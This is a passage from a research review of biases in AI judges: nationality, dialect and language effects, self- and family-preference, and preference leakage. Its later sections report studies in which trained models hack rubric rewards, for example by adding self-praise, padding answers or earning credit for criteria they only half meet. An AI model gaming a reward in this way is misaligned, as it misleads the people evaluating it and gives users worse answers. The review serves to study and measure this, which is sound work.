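These figures are weak evidence of prejudice, because the added sentence is irrelevant to the question and a judge might mark the answer down for that alone. Swapping the labels, as Marioriyad and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Some of the reversals may also be noise. Across all the features Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong choices to correct ones.

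*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used GPT-4o to compare persuasive messages and found that gendered words barely affected its judgements. Replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones produced a pattern of results that correlated with the original at about 0.99.

Nationality can matter more when the subject is political. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times with different information about its source, for 192,000 ratings in all. All four agreed less when told that the author was "a person from China". Compared with ratings made without a source, agreement on international relations fell by 24 percentage points for DeepSeek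 Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and fewer than three for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reasoning was that a Chinese author should support the official position that Taiwan is part of China. This looks more like an assumption about what Chinese people ought to believe than a general bias against them. On the war in Gaza, the model's agreement was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese authors than for unattributed ones. Germani and Spitale also measured agreement rather than quality, and a good judge should be able to give high marks to a well-argued essay it disagrees with.

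The political content of an answer can also affect its score. Germani and Spitale describe earlier work in which reward models favoured left-leaning statements even after training on verified facts instead of people's preferences. They suggest that the training data and the reward models' design are responsible, whereas Christian and colleagues say the original study left open where the bias came from.

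### Weak coverage and learned preference

A judge trained on little Swahili may miss a factual error in a Swahili answer or fail to recognise a good answer. Another judge may understand Swahili well but still choose an English answer over an equally good Swahili one because it has learned to prefer English. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish judgement errors, which come from limited knowledge or reasoning, from judgement biases, which come from features unrelated to quality.

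Weak coverage of Swahili in the training data and a preference for English need different tests and remedies. Researchers can test for weak coverage by giving the judge two Swahili answers and seeing whether it picks the better one, and for a preference by giving it the same answer in both languages and seeing whether it favors the English version. More Swahili training data should help with weak coverage but may not change a preference for English. Evaluators can sometimes avoid the effect of that preference by only comparing answers in the same language, but this won't help a judge that can't tell good Swahili answers from bad ones.

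In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for both faults. They used 1,843 pairs of better and worse replies, and rules that converted mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety that many Black Americans speak.

All 17 models picked the better reply less often after the text was converted to African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a reply that gave out a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues think the rarity of African American Language in preference data may be part of the reason, which would make this mostly a problem of gaps in the data.

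When the researchers compared scores for the same reply in the two varieties, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. This looks like a learned preference, but awkward conversions may have lowered the other scores, since speakers had rated some of the rules' earlier output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly social media posts, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two had no clear preference. Those posts were unlike the chatbot replies that reward models usually score, so neither result settles whether the models learned to prefer mainstream English.

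Two studies found dialect effects in general-purpose language models. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), models gave the two dialect versions of a text different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rating traits were biased against tweets in African American English, whether they saw one tweet at a time or two together. Naming the dialect made the bias stronger. Neither study had models grade AI output, so both are only indirect evidence about AI judges.

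### How judging varies by language

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested for both weak coverage and learned preference across languages. When both answers were in the same language, judges did consistently better in European languages than in African ones, and the gap was larger for questions about culture. When the answers were in different languages, judges favoured the more widely used language. This may be partly because judges prefer predictable text, and they have seen far more text in major languages. But the study found only a slight correlation between predictability and the language bias, so predictability can't fully explain it.

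For a broader view, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed language-processing papers that used AI judges. Of 650 papers that mentioned the practice, only 33 used judges in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. Three of the studies it covers measured how judges performed across languages:

- Fu and Liu (2025) measured the consistency of verdicts across 25 languages. The average was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, and consistency was especially poor in languages with little data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.
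- Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people when they scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, two languages of India. They also agreed less on answers with culturally specific details.
- Hada and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores when people disagreed. This was most pronounced in languages with less data or a non-Latin script.

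The GPT-4 result makes the two faults harder to distinguish, because a judge that gives high marks whenever it is unsure will overrate answers in languages it handles poorly. Its scores for those languages will then tend to be too high even though it has no preference for them. An evaluator who saw only the high scores might conclude that the AI system being tested was excellent in Bengali.

Checking judges against human ratings would catch this, but researchers often leave out some of the languages they use the judge in. In the multilingual review, 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, though not always in every language they used. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three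 of those used judges in languages with little data, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

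## Whether judges favour their own and related models

The training that shapes a judge's preferences also shapes the answers it writes. If training leads a model to favour a certain structure or tone, its own answers will probably have it, and so will answers from related models, such as other sizes or versions from the same developer. The judge may then score those answers higher than they deserve. This bias is called self-preference when the answers are the judge's own and same-family preference when they come from a related model.

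A judge's bias towards its own answers, or towards those of related models, is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons. If careful human raters would also have picked it 70 times, there is no sign of bias. If they would have picked it 55 times, the judge has given itself 15 wins too many. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its win rate alone whether it is biased.

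### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

One remedy is to have different judges grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers to 194 questions and saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measured whether judges favour other models from their own family.

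An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. The table shows the average support for each family's answers.

| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

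All four model families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The Llama gain differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.

Comparing one judge's support for different families is misleading, because the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased, since it gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, while the Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. When the answers stay the same and only the judge changes, Qwen and Yi have the same lift, 0.076.

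Part of each lift comes from the other judges favouring their own families. When the Yi judge favours Yi over Qwen in a pairwise comparison, it lowers Qwen's support from outside judges. If every judge boosted its own family equally, a boost of about 5 points would produce the 6.7-point lift.

The method also can't distinguish favouritism from a real difference in standards. The Qwen judge might notice something good in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss. As a check, Awuni and colleagues had two researchers compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The two agreed on 266 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the family effect. Their kappa was only 0.48, though, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

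Position bias probably reduced the measured preference. The judges' verdicts changed on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and each of those pairs counted as half a win for each side. Among the consistent verdicts the lift was 21 points, but that isn't a better estimate, because far more of those verdicts came from Qwen, the most consistent judge, than from Gemma.

### Newer models ranking their own medical answers

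In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to eight much newer models and to the judges' own answers. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

The study's average ranks and win rates can be used to calculate how each model ranked its own answers and how the other seven judges ranked them. Ranks run from 1 (first) to 8 (last).

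| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

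Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 gained only one place, but the other judges already ranked its answers near the top, which left almost no room for a larger gain. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom but still slightly higher than the other judges did, a preference that a count of wins would have missed.

Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this bias. For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with a label on each answer naming the model that wrote it. With the labels, the average gain fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges must therefore have been responding mainly to something in the answers themselves. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference either.

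Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions. When GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer second and seven other models rank it fifth, the seven are more likely to be right, but they could all be making the same mistake.

### Criteria that a program can check

Some criteria have a definite answer, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes without relying on other judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two sets of tasks with such criteria. One required models to follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and the other required them to write code that passed a series of tests. A program determined which criteria each output met, and 12 AI judges then marked the same criteria by reading the output.

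The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed them:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passed)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it must rarely have passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by that small number can inflate the ratio. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but for most of them the difference could have been due to chance.

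Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with human-written criteria, many of which are a matter of opinion. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five judges from different families. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 raised its own score by roughly 4 points out of 100, which could easily change the order of leading models. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by nearly 11 points, and Llama 4 Maverick by almost none. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

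A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias, lowering the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. Some bias remained because judges from different families sometimes pass the same faulty output. On the simple instructions, the reduction was too small to be sure of.

### Whether familiarity explains the preference

If judges aren't relying on names, they may be favouring text that is familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to that model. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own model family and about 25% in answers from other families.

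When the researchers added this predictability to a statistical model that already accounted for quality, length and style, the estimated effect of coming from the same family fell by 61%.

That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Similar training could make an answer easier for the judge to predict and also closer to the kind of answer the judge rates highly, without one causing the other. Clear writing may also be easier to predict, so some of the apparent effect of familiarity may be due to quality. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

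Pombal and colleagues found that predictability did not fully explain their results. When they compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judges, judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failures on code as those of unrelated models, though the ratio was close to 1 on the medical criteria. The researchers also asked each judge to guess whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.9 for outputs that judges recognised as their own and 0.7 for those they didn't. But a judge may recognise its work by its style, so this result doesn't rule out a broader kind of familiarity.

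Changing the style of the answers is a more direct test. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare their own answers with another model's, and used two outside AI judges as the standard. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B picked its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the outside judges did. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, the gap fell to 7.2 points. For the 70B version, it fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. Chen and colleagues also found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both.

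These results suggest that style accounts for a good part of the preference, at least in older open models. They don't show that predictability is the feature of style that matters. To test this, researchers would have to vary how predictable an answer is to the judge without changing its quality.

### When the judge doesn't know the right answer

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't work out the right one. A model that gets a maths problem wrong, for example, will probably have trouble marking solutions to it, whoever wrote them.

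Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They measured how often a judge preferred its own answer to a better reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's, also worse than the reference, and measured how often the judge preferred that. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first rate exceeded the second.

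| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Extra votes compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

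Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the usual method would have reported. With the control, the judge showed no self-preference or preferred the other model's answer in 44% of the experiments. The remaining self-preference varied widely, and some of the larger models still strongly favoured themselves. The Qwen2.5 72B result for maths comes from only 20 questions.

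The control also changes which models look biased. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference. In their study, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the outside judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But a model that votes at random will choose its own answers half the time, even if they are almost never the better ones. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed data from that study, the 0.5B model gave no extra votes to its own answers when they were worse, while the 14B model gave 9.2 points extra.

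The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. It would also have subtracted same-family preference if some of the replacement answers came from models related to the judge. Most of the judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

More importantly, a judge can pass this test and still give its own model an unfair advantage. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong, with only ten missed by both. Model A then marks both sets of answers. On questions it got wrong, it accepts 40% of the wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. On questions it got right, it accepts only 5% of the wrong answers.

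| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted, on questions A got wrong | 12 of 30 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted, on questions A got right | none to mark | 1 of 20 |
| Total score | 82 | 75 |

Model A scores itself 7 points above an equally good rival because all of its own mistakes are on questions it judges poorly. The control would show no self-preference, since the model does not favour answers for being its own.

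GPT-5's very high ratio on code may be partly because a model that misunderstood a task when writing a program could easily misunderstand it again when checking the program. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups. But they defined difficulty by how well all 12 judges did, which doesn't identify the tasks that GPT-5 in particular had misunderstood.

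### Models that mark themselves down

Some judges appear to be biased against their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. They then had each model judge these pairs in both orders.

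The researchers counted how often a model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often the judge picked a given answer both times from equally good pairs by other models.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
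| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no preference either way. Seven were poor judges in general, picking the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

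These results depend on the judgements of two AI judges, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about which answers were equally good. Three human experts grouped a sample of difficult cases by quality, and their grouping matched the AI judges' on about 80% of pairs. If both AI judges slightly overrate Claude's answers, Claude would appear to underrate its own answers even if it judged them fairly.

The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of ordinary style preferences. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to long answers will favour its own if they are long and mark them down if they are short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have got its low figure this way, without any tendency to mark down answers because they are its own.

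Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard instead. Nine models answered almost 600 prompts, and three trained human raters and the same nine models scored every answer. The researchers then fitted an equation to the scores, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = general leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-model bonus + family bonus

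The first term accounts for a judge that scores every model generously, and the second for one whose scores are more or less spread out than people's. The bonuses measure the remaining difference when a judge grades its own answers or those of a related model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave bonuses to themselves and related models. Llama 3 8B gave itself a negative bonus, especially for faithfulness to the source. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

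*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than human raters did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The subtraction removes any difference from human taste that AI judges share. The result was positive for most combinations of judge and related model.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

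That shared preference can be much stronger than any preference for a particular model. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The same five models wrote the machine-made descriptions, so each judged its own text as well as text by the other four.

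All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses the same data to test whether each model had an additional preference for its own writing. It estimates how appealing each writer was to all the judges and how much each judge liked machine-written text in general. The preference that remains when a model judges its own text is the own-model premium. For products, the models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points.

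| Texts | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 points | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 points | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | +5.4 points | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | +1.9 points | −0.8 to 4.6 |

Żatuchin tested how easily chance could produce the overall premium by shuffling which judge counted as each writer's own model, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the one observed. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

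The five models are old, and the newest are Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The task also differs from most AI judging, because every comparison included a human text and no model had to choose between its own text and another model's. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and states that the question is relevant to that business. The data and counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

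Judges from other developers can't reveal a preference that all the judges share. If five AI judges from five developers all prefer a chatbot's answer to a doctor's, they may agree only because they all favour machine-written text. Human ratings are the obvious way to check this. The problem is less serious in a test that compares only AI systems, although a system that writes in a more typical machine style could still benefit.

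### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since summaries seem to produce less self-preference than open-ended answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most judges gave their own model a smaller bonus on summaries. Roytburg and colleagues found that the GPT models they tested on news summaries preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model that judged its own summaries. That model's scores were within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges, though the test was too small to detect a slight bias. A summary has to stick to its source, which may leave less room for a model's own habits.

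A judge's bias towards its own or related models can change from one task to the next. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly twice as likely to pass its own faulty code as other models' code, but showed little or no such preference on simple instructions and medical criteria. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Its Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but its Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its relatives than the other judges were. On the general questions that Awuni and colleagues used, the Qwen judge had favoured its family by 7.6 points. A bias measured on one task is therefore a poor basis for correcting scores on another.

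Measured self-preference also depends on the baseline. Comparing a judge with human raters does not remove preferences that AI judges share, so a judge may seem to favour itself when it would rate any machine-written answer as highly. Comparing it with outside AI judges removes those shared preferences but not legitimate differences in judgement. Using another model's wrong answers as the baseline removes the effect of the judge's ignorance, including the part that would distort a real ranking.

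Researchers also measure self-preference in different ways. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. By that measure, it showed the least self-preference of the eight models. But when it ranked the answers, it put its own above 94% of competing answers and about two places higher than the other judges did. It probably scored all answers strictly, and other models' answers even more strictly than its own. Its judging would therefore hurt its own answers under a fixed pass mark but help them in a ranking.

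The disagreement about whether judges are "narcissists" is also partly about definitions. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a judge treats its own bad answer better than another model's, which is the right question for testing whether models recognise and favour themselves. Someone using the judge to rank models needs to know how much undeserved credit each model gets, whatever the reason. That undeserved credit can remain even when careful controls remove most of the apparent favouritism towards the judge's own bad answers.

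## How a judge's bias passes into new models and decisions

An AI judge that gives undeserved credit when ranking finished models misleads people who read the ranking. If its scores are used as training rewards, the undeserved credit also changes the model being trained. A related judge that then evaluates this model may overrate the same things, making the change look like progress.

Developers have trained models on AI feedback since at least 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it to make a chatbot less harmful. The practice is now common. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) reports that almost all developers now include a stage that trains the model on preferences, which can come from people or from AI. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) describes growing use of rubric grades as rewards, which lets developers train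 on medical or scientific questions that no program can mark. Both accounts come from university researchers, not developers.

### How a reward changes a model

The standard training objective balances two aims: earning a high average reward and staying close to the original model. For any question, the best balance gives each answer this probability:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

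The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the original. (Many papers use β for the strength of the pull towards the original, which is the inverse.)

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the two are equally good. The judge scores the flattering answer too high, by an amount that comes to 0.5 after multiplying by β. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the flattering answer now has a weight of 0.5 × 1.65 ≈ 0.82, and the plain one still has 0.5. After dividing each weight by their total, the model gives the flattering answer 62% of the time.

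If the judge had added the same bonus to both answers, it would have cancelled out in the scaling. The judge's leniency does harm here only because it favours flattery. The bonus also multiplies how often the model already gives the flattering answer. If that answer had started at 1%, the same bonus would have raised it only to 1.6%.

The formula describes where ideal training would end. Real training may stop earlier or leave out the pull towards the original model, in which case the formula sets no limit on how far the model drifts.

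### Training on a judge with a planted bias

A bias is hard to trace through training when nobody knows exactly what the judge is biased towards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to their judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The judge scored answers as usual, and a second copy added 0.5 to the score (before any multiplication by β) if it found a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction following and health questions.

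In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias: its score with the bonus kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. It never did so in the other two settings, blessings on instruction tasks and the fixed format on health questions. Wang and colleagues think the model produced blessings and the fixed format too rarely in those settings for the bonus to reinforce them, which fits the formula.

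The model also picked up the bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at around step 116 of training, but didn't begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise until about step 478. This was probably because answers with self-praise were more often bad early on, so the rest of the score discouraged them.

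The damage was clearest for self-praise. The original model scored 42.8 on the medical test HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Results on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to general questions, partly hid the problem. The model that had learned self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured some of the habits the self-praising model had picked up, though the two-point difference could also be chance.

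### Training on ordinary judges

A planted bonus is cruder than most real biases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B using two judges with only their existing faults, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted those that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

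With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions before levelling off, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The model was getting better at earning credit it didn't deserve. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. In about a third of all wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

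A judge that makes few such mistakes can still pass on a preference to the model it is used to train. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, using the same medical rubrics and instructions each time. The table shows how long the trained model's answers became with each of the four judges that have published length figures.

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
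|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the accurate judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, produced the longest answers here, though it marked separate criteria in one study and gave an overall score in the other. The extra length doesn't seem to have been necessary. When Liu and colleagues penalised long answers during training with GPT-4o-mini, the average length fell to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose slightly.

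GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers on HealthBench, so it could have favoured the model it had trained. But on a sample of 1,000 questions, it gave higher scores to the models trained with Gemini and DeepSeek. Training on a judge's rewards therefore doesn't guarantee the highest score from that judge, at least when other judges give better rewards.

### When a related judge checks the result

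*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using rewards from a judge model, ByteDance's Doubao-mini. Two other judges then graded the answers against physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One was Doubao-lite, from the same family as Doubao-mini, and the other was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Score on the physicians' criteria | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Doubao-lite |
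|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| After training | 26.0 | 69.8 |
| Change | −28.1 | −8.2 |

Training cut the model's score by more than half when DeepSeek graded it. The model's answers were about four times as long as before and often buried the important advice. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. A team that used only Doubao-lite would have seen a modest loss and a gain of nearly 18 points on the kind of rubric used in training.

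Doubao-lite was already more lenient than DeepSeek before training, when it scored the model 24 points higher, and the gap grew to 44 points afterwards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends checking for a widening gap by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the model every 20 steps. A constant difference in leniency would leave the gap unchanged, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

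DeepSeek isn't a perfect standard either, although it agreed with physicians on such criteria almost as well as the average physician did. The comparison also can't show whether Doubao-lite missed the damage because it was related to the training judge or because it grades less carefully. The researchers blame the loss mainly on how the reward added up points, which let the model leave out crucial advice and make up the points with easy, less important additions. When they grouped the same criteria so that the model earned points for a group only by meeting every criterion in it, its score as graded by DeepSeek was 34.9 instead of 26.0.

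### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also reach a model through the text it learns from. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of answers and train a smaller "student" model to imitate them. If the strong model or one of its relatives then judges the student, the student may get credit for having picked up a familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and described three ways in which the writer and the judge can be related:

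- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, which gave six student models. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen without instruction tuning, which were less likely to have already learned another chatbot's style. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students in pairs on two public sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

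The table shows one such contest on AlpacaEval 2.0, between the Mistral student of GPT-4o and the Mistral student of Gemini.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% with GPT-4o as judge, 19.9% above its average of 45.95%. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as judge, 16.9% above its average of 54.05%. The mean of the two scores is 18.4%.

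Across both sets of questions, the average scores varied greatly with the pair of teachers:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students similar win rates, which doesn't prove that either judge was fair. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both overrated GPT-4o's student by ten points, the score would still be zero. A high score doesn't show which judge is wrong, either. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against those people's judgements, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama 3.3 least.

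Scores were generally higher when the judge was more closely related to the student's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged, 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and only 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The score also rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and set the teacher's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, with the rest written by people or by a mixture of other models. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared, so even a small amount of text from the judge could tilt an evaluation slightly.

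Training a student on a judge's preferences alone seems to pass on less of the judge's taste than training it on the judge's text. In one variation, instead of writing answers, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two existing ones. Students trained on those choices had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teachers' own text.

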